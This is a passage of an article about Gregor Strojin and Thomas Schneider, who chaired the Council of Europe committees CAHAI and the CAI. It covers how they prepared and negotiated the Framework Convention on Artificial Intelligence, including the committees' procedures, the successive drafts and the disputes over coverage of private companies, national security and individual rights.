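# Gregor Strojin and Thomas Schneider: the chairs behind the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

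## The two committees and the two chairs

Gregor Strojin, a Slovenian lawyer, and Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, chaired the two committees that prepared the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). This Council of Europe treaty (the Convention) addresses how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As a framework convention, it binds states to general principles and leaves them much choice in how to carry these out.

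Strojin chaired the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which from 2019 to 2021 studied whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. Schneider chaired its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which negotiated the treaty from 2022. Governments make the decisions in the Council of Europe, so any judgement of either man's part in the treaty has to start from what a committee chair can do.

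### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states. It had 47 until Russia ceased to be a member on 16 March 2022, less than three weeks before the CAI first met.

People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union. All 27 EU states belong to it, but so do the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. The larger difference is that the EU passes laws, and an EU regulation such as the 2024 AI Act applies directly to companies and authorities in every EU country. The Council of Europe cannot do this and works mainly through treaties, the best known being the European Convention on Human Rights. By September 2020 it had concluded more than 220 of them, according to its *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020). These treaties owe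 their legal existence to the consent of the states that sign and ratify them, as the Council of Europe's *About Treaties* explains, and are not acts of the organisation itself.

A treaty starts with a mandate from the Council of Europe's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. The deputies issued two mandates for AI. The Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), which took effect on 11 September 2019, instructed CAHAI to examine the feasibility and potential elements of a legal framework by the end of 2021. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) then instructed the new committee to run an international negotiation, with a text due by 15 November 2023. Under both mandates, each member state chose its own representatives and had one vote.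 The EU, observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, civil society groups and technology companies took part without a vote.

Once the government experts have a draft, they send it to the Committee of Ministers, which asks the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, for an opinion before adopting the text. According to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms, adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit. Adoption makes the wording final but does not bind any state. A state that signs declares its intention to become a party, and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It gives its definitive consent only by ratifying, and the treaty enters into force when enough states have done so. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened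 it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

### What a chair can and cannot do

The chair has few formal powers. Schneider's came from the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which entered into force on 1 January 2022, the day the CAI's mandate began. Strojin's committee worked under its predecessor, *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24* (2011).

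Under the 2021 rules, the chair conducts the proceedings, calls to order speakers who stray from the subject, and may sum up the conclusions at any point. Summing up probably matters most in a committee that does not vote on substance, because the discussion can move on if the chair states what members have agreed and nobody objects. The Secretary General, who heads the organisation's staff, draws up each agenda in close consultation with the chair. The chair also remains a national representative and can speak and vote as one unless an additional expert from the same country sits on the committee. Schneider headed the Swiss delegation while he chaired the negotiation.

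Between meetings the chair works with the bureau, a small elected group that helps conduct the committee's business and supervises the preparation of meetings. The bureau cannot decide matters of substance. At the first CAHAI bureau meeting, which Strojin chaired and Schneider attended, members discussed a possible outline for the feasibility study, criteria for admitting observers, and meeting dates, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2019). Strojin also told them about a letter from the Russian delegation, which wanted a special status at bureau meetings, and the bureau asked for a legal opinion. The next day the full committee decided in principle to let other member states take part in the bureau's work without voting rights, and it admitted Russia and four other states to the January meeting.

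Texts are harder to attribute. The rules make the Secretary General responsible for preparing a committee's documents and drafting its meeting reports, but in practice the committee's staff, the secretariat, does this work. The rules give the chair no standing right to table a draft treaty. The CAI gave Schneider that task at its first meeting, when it mandated the chair to prepare a draft before the next plenary, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). At the same meeting, the delegations discussed an outline of the treaty's elements that the secretariat had written. Schneider was therefore responsible for the "zero draft" of June 2022, but the secretariat had already worked on its contents, and the mandate alone does not show who chose which words.

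A chair may also speak for the committee. The Committee of Ministers' working groups can invite chairs to report on progress, and Strojin presented CAHAI's results to the CAI in April 2022. CAHAI's bureau kept a check on this role by agreeing in 2019 to consider requests for outside appearances case by case.

A chair cannot use a vote to force a text on the states. CAHAI and the CAI were both ad hoc committees, and under the 2021 rules such a committee may decide only procedural matters by voting. On substance it must make a unanimous recommendation or, if it cannot, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. The chair cannot avoid this rule by calling a disputed article procedural, because that takes a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. A majority could in theory have sent a contested draft to the ministers, but the objections would have been attached, and any state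 that disliked the result could have declined to sign.

In June 2020, Together Against Cybercrime International failed to win unanimous support for observer status in CAHAI. Strojin had no casting vote, and in December the committee referred the matter to the Committee of Ministers. In April 2022, the CAI agreed unanimously to recommend a legally binding instrument, open to non-member states. According to EU Monitor, the Committee of Ministers responded on 30 June by instructing the CAI to proceed quickly with a binding convention.

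### Gregor Strojin

Strojin came to AI through the courts, having worked at the Supreme Court of Slovenia since 2002. According to *Gregor Strojin*, his profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), he has a master's degree in international and comparative law and specialises in information technology and intellectual property. In 2018 he became State Secretary at the Ministry of Justice, a post just below the minister. His stated interests are how technology affects human rights and how it can improve the quality of justice and access to it. By April 2022, the CAI's list of participants gave his post as senior adviser at the Supreme Court.

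The Council of Europe's early work on AI also covered the courts. In 2018 its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, which studies how courts perform, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The charter sets out five principles for the automated processing of judicial decisions and data, and *The CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2018) presents it as the first European instrument to set out such principles. The Council of Europe's report on the adoption said the commission believed AI could improve the efficiency and quality of justice if courts introduced it responsibly. Strojin took office about a year later, and his OECD profile does not mention any part in drafting the charter, so it should not be credited to him without further evidence.

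### Thomas Schneider

Schneider's background is in internet diplomacy. The OECD's *Thomas Schneider* describes him as an ambassador and the director of international affairs at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. The CAI's list of participants for April 2022 gives his title as "vice-director" of the office, and RegHorizon's *Thomas Schneider*, an undated biography, gives it as "co-director" of international affairs. Since 2003 he has coordinated the Swiss follow-up to the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society. He organised the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Geneva in December 2017 for the Swiss government.

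From 2014 to 2017 Schneider chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. The United States government had long overseen, by contract, the running of the central registers on which these depend, known as the IANA functions. In 2014 it announced that it would give up this role, and the contract ended in 2016. Governments had to agree on a common position on the handover, but they differed on how much say they should have in the new arrangement. Both biographies credit Schneider with negotiating the compromise among them. Their wording is nearly identical, so they are best treated as one account, quite possibly his own. He did hold the office, which gave him practice in chairing a group of governments that had to agree.

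He also knew the Council of Europe's procedures from chairing its Steering Committee on Media and Information Society in 2018 and 2019. He was the committee's vice-chair for the next two years, while he sat on CAHAI's bureau.

### Their offices, 2019 to 2025

CAHAI elected Strojin as chair on the afternoon of 18 November 2019, the first day of its first meeting. Two directors from the secretariat had presided until then. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2019) lists Peggy Valcke of Belgium as vice-chair and Schneider as one of five other bureau members. Its *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) records Strojin's re-election by acclamation. The remaining dates come from the CAI's lists of decisions.

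| Meeting | Strojin | Schneider |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI, first meeting, Strasbourg, 18–20 November 2019 | Chair, for one year | Bureau member, for the whole mandate |
| CAHAI, third meeting, online, 15–17 December 2020 | Chair, until the end of the mandate (31 December 2021) | Bureau member |
| CAI, first meeting, Rome, 4–6 April 2022 | Vice-chair, for one year | Chair, for one year |
| CAI, fifth meeting, Strasbourg, 19–21 April 2023 | Vice-chair, second one-year term | Chair, second one-year term |
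| CAI, eleventh meeting, Strasbourg, 17–19 September 2024 | No office | Vice-chair, until 31 December 2025 |

The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) gives Schneider a one-year second term, which would have ended in April 2024. But the committee held no plenary between mid-March and mid-September of that year, and he was still chair when he opened the September meeting. He therefore held the office when the ministers adopted the Convention and when the first states signed it.

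At that September meeting, the CAI elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain to succeed Schneider as chair, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024). Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law in Madrid, had belonged to the bureau since 2022. Schneider became vice-chair and kept that post in the committee's final period, as the last bureau list in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* confirms. The CAI's mandate ended on 31 December 2025, and a Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies replaced it. Council of Europe pages from 2026 therefore list Schneider as "former Vice-Chair", although his earlier post as chair was more important.

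The two committees shared several leaders, which makes it harder to divide the credit between their chairs. Of the nine people the CAI elected as chair, vice-chair and bureau members in April 2022, five had held office in CAHAI from its first meeting: Schneider, Strojin, Valcke, Siiri Aulik of Estonia and Marco Bellezza of Italy. Schneider had helped steer Strojin's study at CAHAI, and Strojin worked alongside him for most of the CAI negotiation.

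### What the Convention contains

The Convention binds states, which must adopt or maintain suitable laws and other measures. Each party must apply it to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). It must also address the risks from other private actors, but has some choice of means and must declare which it has chosen. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law. Its principles cover human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Where AI leads to violations of human rights, parties must provide accessible and effective remedies, to the extent that their international obligations require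 them. This includes giving affected people enough information to contest a decision and a real possibility of complaining to an authority. Parties must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to the severity and probability of harm, and must assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Alongside the treaty, the CAI developed HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing such risks and impacts. Each party must have an independent domestic mechanism to oversee compliance. Representatives of the parties meet in a Conference of the Parties to consult on how to apply the treaty, make recommendations and consider amendments. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the conference cannot fine a state or rule on an individual's complaint.

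## Strojin and the case for a binding treaty, 2019 to 2021

CAHAI began without an agreed plan for a treaty. Its mandate referred only to a legal framework, which could have consisted of recommendations alone, but by the end of 2021 the committee was recommending a binding instrument. Strojin led its meetings and made its case in public, while working groups chaired by other people did most of the drafting.

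### How the committee worked

At its first meeting, in November 2019, CAHAI instructed its bureau to map the existing treaties, the non-binding guidelines, and AI's risks and opportunities, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. The members planned to meet again in March 2020 but did not meet until July. From December 2020 they held every plenary online.

Three working groups prepared the texts:

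- The policy development group wrote the feasibility study. Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry led it, with Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry as co-chair.
- The consultations and outreach group prepared the public consultation. Its co-chairs were Victoria Alsina and Andrey Neznamov, who was also in charge of AI regulation at the Russian bank Sberbank.
- The legal frameworks group began work in February 2021 on provisions that a treaty might contain. Its co-chairs were Peggy Valcke, CAHAI's vice-chair, and Riccardo Villa of the Italian foreign ministry.

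The bureau met on 23 November 2020, three weeks before the plenary that would decide on the feasibility study. As chair, Strojin called for a structured and clear debate, and told the secretariat to compile the delegations' comments paragraph by paragraph and circulate the new version in good time. He was firmer with the outreach group. According to the Council of Europe's report, he stressed that its output had to be realistic and feasible in the time left, and Neznamov agreed to deliver by 4 December. The bureau also supported bringing in Strojin, Teves and Schneider to help finish the group's documents. Schneider presented the consultation plan to the plenary in February 2021.

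Others argued for a treaty at that meeting. Teves said his group considered a legally binding instrument the most appropriate way forward. Jan Kleijssen, a director in the secretariat, pointed out that the Parliamentary Assembly had already called for one. The bureau warned against pre-empting the plenary. Strojin's recorded remarks all concerned procedure and planning, as one would expect of a chair whose members had not yet decided.

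Strojin did lobby for the work on AI itself. He told the bureau that he had written to the Secretary General about including it in the organisation's four-year strategic framework. In February 2021 Kleijssen told the legal frameworks group that AI had become a strategic priority, as the Council of Europe's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021) records. Strojin's letter may have helped, but Germany, which then held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers, had also made AI a priority.

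### The argument Strojin presented at Bled

CAHAI completed its feasibility study on 17 December 2020. Strojin (2021), in *AI Regulation*, presented its case to the Bled eConference in Slovenia on 28 June 2021. He began by conceding that there is "no legal vacuum", because human rights, data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to AI. His slides then list four problems with relying on that law, and the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) gives the reasoning behind each.

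First, the law has substantive and procedural gaps. A substantive gap is a right or duty that is missing or too general to be useful. Anti-discrimination law, for instance, protects listed characteristics such as ethnicity. If an AI system finds that users of a particular browser will pay more, an online shop can charge them more without breaking that law, because browser choice is not a protected characteristic. A procedural gap leaves people unable to enforce rights they already have. Someone who suspects that a system discriminated against them will struggle to prove it without knowing how the system reached its decision.

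Second, protection is uneven because so many instruments overlap that authorities struggle to apply them consistently to AI. CAHAI also feared that judges in different countries would read different safeguards into the same general right. Third, developers are unsure which rules they must meet, and this may hold back useful products as well as harmful ones.

The fourth problem is that soft law, meaning guidelines and other non-binding commitments, "has major limitations". CAHAI objected that compliance depends on the goodwill of those involved and that nobody can enforce the rules. It still wanted soft law as a supplement, because governments can adopt and revise it quickly.

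These problems led CAHAI to propose a binding "horizontal" instrument, one that applies across all sectors. It would set out common principles and some more specific provisions, without being so prescriptive that it would quickly become outdated. Further instruments, binding or not, could deal with particular sectors.

Very little of this was Strojin's own. His two slides on the legal framework reproduce two consecutive paragraphs of the study's conclusions word for word, his human dignity slide repeats one of its lists, and the four problems summarize longer chapters. The phrase "major limitations" bluntly but fairly restates CAHAI's view that voluntary approaches were not enough on their own. His emphasis shows most clearly in his subtitle, "Emerging binding legal instruments". CAHAI had told the ministers only that a framework "could include" a binding instrument, and the ministers did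 not instruct the CAI to press ahead with a binding convention until a year after the talk.

CAHAI considered two alternatives to a new treaty for filling these gaps. The first was a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. This would have been the strongest statement of commitment, but CAHAI thought it unsuitable for detailed requirements and did not want to add to the workload of the overburdened European Court of Human Rights. It also objected that a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, but this objection is weak because, as CAHAI acknowledged a few pages later, the same is true of any new convention. The second alternative was to amend existing treaties such as Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty. CAHAI had a better argument against this option. AI can harm people without processing their personal data, so several treaties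 would have needed amending to cover what a single new one could.

### From human dignity to duties on states

The study lists nine groups of principles, rights and duties that a treaty might include. Human dignity comes first, and Strojin used it as his example at Bled. The study shows how far CAHAI had moved beyond general principles by the end of 2020.

The Council of Europe's text is based on the idea that dignity is the foundation of all human rights and must be safeguarded even where the law permits limits on other rights. For AI, this means that nobody should use a system to treat people as things to sort, rate or manipulate. CAHAI inferred that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and, in principle, be able to avoid one where it could significantly affect their lives. It also inferred that some tasks may have to remain with humans.

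It then turned these ideas into rights and duties:

| Rights of individuals | Duties of states |
|---|---|
| To dignity, life, and physical and mental integrity | To reserve tasks for humans where performance by a machine risks violating dignity |
| To be told that one is interacting with an AI system, in particular where confusion could affect dignity | To require those who deploy AI systems to tell people so whenever confusion may arise |
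| To refuse interaction with an AI system where it can adversely affect dignity | |

The right to know is nearly ready for a treaty because it comes with a duty that a state could write into its own law. The right to refuse is less complete. CAHAI did not say who would judge whether dignity was at stake. The list also contains no matching duty to provide a human alternative, although under other headings CAHAI proposed a right to human assistance, particularly in public services. CAHAI gave no examples of the tasks that states should reserve for humans.

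The value of such a list to individuals depended on the type of treaty. An ordinary convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, but under a framework convention, people could not rely on these rights until their own state had passed legislation. CAHAI left both options open, so it had drafted quite specific rights without deciding whether anyone could invoke them directly.

### Objections and answers

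CAHAI discussed the main objections in the study. It accepted that a convention with detailed obligations might be premature. States might refuse to join a rigid treaty, or, if many joined, its rules could obstruct research that might save lives. CAHAI's answer was to keep the obligations general, or to adopt a framework convention and add detailed protocols later. This would make it easier for states to sign but would also give them more freedom to do little.

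CAHAI replied that legal uncertainty was itself an obstacle to innovation. It noted that some companies, including Microsoft and IBM, had asked for regulation. This showed that parts of the industry would accept rules, though not necessarily the ones CAHAI had in mind.

Duplication had been a concern from the first meeting, when delegations asked for coordination with the European Union and the OECD. The EU was preparing its own AI regulation, but CAHAI argued that the Council of Europe could also address democracy and the rule of law, which the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI had not explicitly covered. Geographical reach was a more persuasive argument. Countries outside Europe can join Council of Europe treaties, and Convention 108 already had 55 parties when the organisation had 47 members.

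Strojin's personal views are harder to find. The clearest is a remark that Global Partners Digital (2022), a civil society organisation with observer status, quoted in November 2022: "No regulation is regulation already." He presumably meant that a government that waits is also making a choice, because AI continues to spread under whatever rules exist. The organisation used the remark to argue against delays in the CAI's negotiations. Strojin was by then the CAI's vice-chair, so he may have made the remark after his time at CAHAI.

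As chair, Strojin mostly explained the committee's task. He opened the legal frameworks group's first meeting by reminding members that they were to produce possible elements for a framework based on Council of Europe standards. In June 2021 he was due to answer questions from the public in a webinar advertised by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2021). *Gregor Strojin and Peggy Valcke*, a press profile carried by the Dutch site 1848, ranked him and his vice-chair joint fourth in a list of "visionaries". The profile opens with Western anxiety about authoritarian states having powerful AI. That framing did not fit CAHAI well, because Russia was a full member and a Russian co-chaired the group responsible for the consultation.

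### The public consultation

Schneider had argued in the bureau for an open online consultation, and the plenary adopted the plan on 26 February 2021. One delegation objected to the wording of a question, according to the Council of Europe's report. The survey was to run from 30 March to 29 April.

In a draft of the questionnaire published by the Council of Europe, respondents could say whether each of the study's proposed rights, including the right to refuse an AI system, was relevant to a future framework. They could also choose a broad definition of AI, one limited to machine learning or to automated decisions, or no definition. In *CAHAI Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI* (2021), the digital rights group CDT Europe asked for a broad definition that included systems supporting human decisions as well as those replacing them.

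The replies filled three volumes of more than 500 pages each. They are better evidence of what organised groups wanted than of public opinion. For example, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law circulated a guide with model answers (ECNL, 2021). In July CAHAI told its two drafting groups to take the results into account, and one delegation asked for a nuanced reading of them.

### What CAHAI settled and what it left open

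By then the delegations' disagreements were clear. In February some members of the legal frameworks group had said that "red lines", or bans on certain uses of AI, were a key part of the committee's mission, while others wanted any such measure to depend on the circumstances. The group left open the question of new human rights. Because the Committee of Ministers would choose the instrument, the group decided to write provisions for a binding treaty that could also be adapted to soft law.

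The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) records other disagreements at the July plenary. Some delegations wanted the treaty to exclude "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Others wanted it to cover the civilian uses so that nobody could use the label to escape the treaty. Members also disagreed about whether a treaty should deal with civil liability (the rules on who pays for damage), and there was no clear majority on how to regulate research.

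CAHAI adopted its final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), at its last plenary, which ended on 2 December 2021. The committee took a firmer position than it had a year earlier, writing that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument", where "transversal" means the same as "horizontal". The committee also said the framework should cover both public and private actors and be open to states outside Europe.

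CAHAI narrowed the human dignity proposals. It kept the right to know that one is interacting with an AI system, but proposed replacing the right to refuse with a right to choose a human "in addition to or instead of" the system. Both were now among the safeguards for decisions affecting people's legal rights or other significant interests, and national law could make exceptions. CAHAI also advised tailoring rights to AI only where existing standards gave too little protection. It leaned towards combining direct rights for individuals with duties on states "where feasible and necessary".

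It proposed that the treaty allow a ban or moratorium on a system that posed an unacceptable risk if no equally effective remedy was available. It singled out both biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance and social scoring that determines access to essential services, but did not recommend an outright ban on either.

CAHAI left other questions to the negotiators. The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence, but CAHAI did not decide whether the treaty should cover national security and dual use. It recommended further study of civil liability. It listed "artificial intelligence system" among the terms to define but did not define it, and it did not choose between an ordinary convention and a framework convention.

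It was not yet certain that the framework would even be binding. The CAI was to negotiate one that "can be composed of" a binding instrument, according to its terms of reference as quoted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2022) for the CAI's first meeting, in Rome that April, scheduled Strojin's account of CAHAI's results before the election of the new chair and listed the 2020 study and the 2021 paper as reference documents for his item.

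## Schneider and the negotiation of the text, 2022 to 2024

When Schneider became chair in April 2022, the CAI had CAHAI's list of possible elements but no treaty text. According to EU Monitor, the Committee of Ministers asked in June 2022 for a convention "focused on general common principles", conducive to innovation and open to states outside the Council of Europe. This narrowed what Schneider could propose. The ministers had asked for general principles and open participation from the start, though critics later objected that the treaty was too general and too accommodating to non-European governments.

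### The five drafts

| Date | Text | Who prepared it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Zero draft | Schneider with the secretariat, for delegations only |
| 6 January 2023 | Revised zero draft | Schneider with the secretariat, after a first round of comments; public from February |
| 7 July 2023 | Consolidated working draft | Schneider with the secretariat, combining provisionally agreed passages with new proposals |
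| 18 December 2023 | Draft after the second reading | The committee, which left rival options side by side |
| 14 March 2024 | Final draft | The committee, for adoption by the ministers |

The EU was not ready to negotiate when the zero draft appeared. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), its delegation explained at the September 2022 plenary that without a mandate, the European Commission and the member states could not take official positions and could only ask questions. The mandate came in November, and negotiations began in January 2023. Drawing on interviews with unnamed participants, Hoxtell found in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until then. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reported that eight civil society organisations criticised the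 EU for the delay at the time. The committee finished four months late.

The early texts were presented as Schneider's, and the cover of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reads "Proposal by the Chair". His part in the drafting is clearest in the July text of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where asterisks mark provisions that he and the secretariat had drafted and the committee had not yet discussed. Of its 34 articles, 21 have an asterisk, including every article on scope, principles, remedies and risk.

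Schneider therefore chose the starting point for negotiating most of the substance, but the delegations could discard it. His July definition of AI covered any "algorithmic system" that used statistical or mathematical methods to generate content or to assist or replace human decisions. By December the committee had replaced it with one nearly identical to the OECD's, which companies had wanted. His clause requiring measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm remained almost unchanged in the adopted treaty.

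Much of Schneider's work on the text was closer to editing than to writing. According to the Council of Europe, in October 2023 the committee told him and the secretariat to turn the delegations' comments into proposals for the next informal drafting meeting. Some of the ideas in his proposals therefore came from governments.

### Who could enter the drafting group

In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty, which excluded civil society groups and companies. The official report names no state as the proposer, but Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, citing the news site Euractiv, attributed the proposal to the United States government. Officials told Hoxtell that they wanted to work faster and speak more candidly, because delegations' positions had been leaking.

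Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote to Schneider asking to join the group or at least to listen. At the January plenary, four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). Schneider replied that the committee had already decided the matter, and invited its voting members to consider whether to change their decision. He argued that involving outside groups in a negotiation did not mean opening every step to them.

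He offered a procedure instead. There would be a plenary before and after each drafting meeting. Observers could propose wording at the first plenary, receive the new draft with reasons within days, and comment again before and during the next plenary. The committee endorsed this and kept the drafting group closed. Two weeks later, the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) still described its signatories as "not part of the drafting group".

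In a slide presentation, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Schneider (2024) later described an "inclusive process" in which more than 70 representatives of civil society, business, and the technical and academic communities had contributed comments and text proposals "until the very last day of negotiations". The records support his claim about comments. In June 2023, for example, according to the Council of Europe, the committee told the drafting group to finish its first reading in light of written suggestions from observers as well as states.

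But the observers could not take part where states drafted the compromises. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to respond to drafts and could not share the drafting group's classified papers with their own members. They often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure the committee had acknowledged them. Schneider's claim describes the consultation fairly but gives a misleading impression of the drafting.

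Schneider also defended the secrecy of the negotiations. In February 2023 he called recent leaks "unacceptable" and argued that delegates had to be able to take positions without being quoted in public, according to the record of his remarks quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty by Stoyanova (2025). She points out that the Council of Europe had refused to publish governments' negotiating positions since the 1960s, so Schneider was enforcing an old practice.

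### A European or a global treaty

Schneider gave his main defence of the treaty in June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024) provides a machine-made transcript. He recalled "hard fights" over whether to write a European treaty based on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, or one that could attract other countries. He said people had criticised him in the media as "too inviting to non-European countries". He answered that most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, or outside Europe. He thought these countries shared Europe's values but applied them differently, and he said the secretariat agreed with him about seeking global reach.

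Since September 2022, non-European delegations had pressed the committee to settle the treaty's overall direction before examining the zero draft in detail. Ten countries from outside Europe eventually took part, along with the Holy See. Some of them put considerable effort into the talks. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the January 2024 plenary names 14 people from Canada and none from six of the voting member states.

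Hoxtell reports that the civil society groups AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL repeatedly warned that without enforceable rights the treaty could become a mere declaration of principles. European governments were less united against Schneider's approach than his account might suggest. The Commission resisted the United States over how the treaty should treat companies, but Hoxtell found that it and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation more important than an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious treaty because the AI Act would protect people in the EU anyway, though it would not protect people in Turkey or the United Kingdom.

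Schneider argued for seeking the signatures of countries outside Europe because most AI comes from them. That is a good reason only if the treaty then affects the companies that build the AI, and the United States was least willing to compromise on this point.

### Private companies

The zero draft applied to AI activities carried out by "public or private actors". Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* described it as covering only the public sector, but Stoyanova is the better authority because she quotes the draft article itself.

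The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Hoxtell attributes this to the limits of what the Biden administration could do without new legislation. American negotiators wanted an "opt-in" model that left companies out unless a state chose to include them, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. The Commission wanted an "opt-out" model that covered companies unless a state exempted them, which would have required the United States to exempt its companies openly from a human rights treaty.

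Schneider's July 2023 draft mentioned neither public nor private actors in its article on scope. This postponed the argument, and the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the December text, contained three options:

- Option A kept the general wording, with no distinction between public and private.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and required states to take "appropriate steps" on other private bodies.
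- Option C covered all actors but let states address risks from private bodies "progressively".

The talks stalled at the January 2024 plenary. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign. As diplomats met to finalise the text, CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty as close to collapse.

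The settlement in Article 3 most resembles option B. To "address risks and impacts" from the activities of private actors not working for public authorities, each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those actors or take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell credits the Commission with the rule that a party must declare its choice.

If a welfare office hires a company to run a system that assesses claims, the treaty applies in full because the company is acting for the state. When the company sells a similar system to a private bank, the state must still address the risks but can choose how.

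No party to the treaty can simply leave companies out, so Hoxtell is only partly right to describe the outcome as a victory for the opt-in model. Stoyanova compares the arrangement to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states but can require them to protect people from harm by private actors. She also finds the two choices hard to tell apart. The explanatory report, the treaty's official commentary, allows administrative and even voluntary measures, so a state could meet a binding duty without passing a law. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally.

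### National security

On national security, the United States wanted the broader treaty. According to Hoxtell's interviews, its officials argued for covering national security so that governments using AI for repression could not join while exempting their worst practices. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act.

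Schneider's July draft contained no general exemption, but it let states restrict the treaty's principles where their own law and international obligations already allowed this, for reasons that included national security, defence and "important economic and financial interests". That month a joint civil society statement, published in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), opposed any blanket exemption for security or defence.

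The December draft contained four versions of a security exemption. Three protected only "essential" security interests and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law, including human rights law. The adopted article omits "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that the activities comply. This makes it harder to argue that a state loses the exemption by breaking human rights law. All four December versions already referred to human rights, and three were stricter than the adopted article, although Hoxtell counts the reference as a success for civil society.

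### From specific rights to general principles

The zero draft gave individuals the right to see records of how a system had been used, to learn that AI had substantially informed a decision affecting their rights, to know that they were dealing with a machine, and to ask for human review. Stoyanova shows that the early drafts attached such rights to a defined "AI subject". The July draft dropped this term and most of the rights. It kept the right to know that one is interacting with an AI system and, "where appropriate", the option of dealing with a human instead. By December that option had gone and the right had become a duty on states to have people notified, and the adopted treaty kept only this duty.

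Schneider and the secretariat wrote the July articles that removed the rights, but the reasons delegates gave for the removal had little to do with him. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led the Spanish delegation, told the EuroDIG panel that Spain and others had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI. He said many governments had no national AI law and did not want an international one first, because detailed rules would be "very difficult to sell" at home. David Fairchild, who led the Canadian delegation, said negotiators had to focus on what everyone could accept, since the United States had no legislation and Canada was still trying to pass its own. He called the result "perhaps reductive".

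Fairchild said the delegations understood human rights well but had few precedents for a legal duty to uphold democracy, and so relied on basic principles. Schneider doubted that states should decide by law what counts as disinformation, and said this would be impossible in Switzerland.

Schneider gave another explanation in his slides of November 2024, that the treaty was never meant to create new substantive rights and only had to ensure that existing protection applied to AI. This fits the final treaty better than it fits his own zero draft, which had proposed several new rights.

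The provision on discrimination also became more general. The July draft listed prohibited grounds, including sexual orientation, gender identity, age and disability, and combinations of them. The provision had no asterisk, so the delegations had provisionally agreed to it. By December they had replaced the list with "any ground, as provided for in applicable international law", and the adopted article has no list either. The general wording avoids leaving anyone out, but a person who relies on a contested ground such as gender identity must now show that international law protects it. The published documents do not show who objected to the list.

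The provisions on remedies fared better in one respect. The July draft required states to give affected people enough information to contest a decision but did not mention complaints. A right to complain appeared in brackets in December and remained in the adopted treaty, although the final text limits remedies to what states' international obligations already require.

### Risk assessment and HUDERIA

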